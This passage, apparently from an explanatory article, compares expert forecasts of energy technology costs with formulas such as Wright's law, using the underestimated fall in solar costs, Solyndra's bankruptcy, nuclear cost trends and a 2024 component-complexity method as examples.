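*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had already tested six such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law produced the best forecasts. In Meng's comparison, the formulas' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the formulas' ranges included those costs much more often. But both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress for almost every technology.

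The misses may be related, because policies and market changes affected the whole energy sector during the period. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers caution that their result covers one period and a group of correlated technologies.

Solar power shows how large such errors can be. Many researchers use integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of later work by Way and others, these models assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but they actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, these rates give total falls of 23% and 80%, so the predicted cost was almost four times the real one.

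Wright's law would have done better but would still have underestimated the fall in solar panel prices. A common estimate is that panels become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total installed capacity. Capacity grew nearly twentyfold in the 2010s, a little over four doublings, which implies a price fall of about 60%. A forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict that growth, which depended on subsidies in Germany and factories in China.

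Fear of looking foolish may have contributed to the error. Ajay Gambhir, a researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall within ten years. Critics of academic caution describe a similar fear, but company experts' central estimates for solar were no bolder than those of academics.

Some founders also lost heavily because they didn't foresee the fall in panel prices. Solyndra, a Californian company founded in 2005, made tube-shaped solar panels without polysilicon, the expensive main material in ordinary panels. Its plan depended on ordinary panels staying expensive, but their price collapsed. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 after borrowing more than $500 million guaranteed by the American government. Its managers had followed the solar market closely and had a strong incentive to predict prices correctly.

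Experts were not too pessimistic about every technology. Verdolini and her colleagues found that experts expected the cost of nuclear power to stay close to its 2010 level, even though it had been rising. Manufacturers make solar panels by the million and so have many chances to improve them, while builders complete few nuclear plants and adapt each one to its site.

Experts seem to be better at judging a technology's characteristics than at predicting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised, then used past data on similar technologies to estimate how quickly costs would fall. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two types of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped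 with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.
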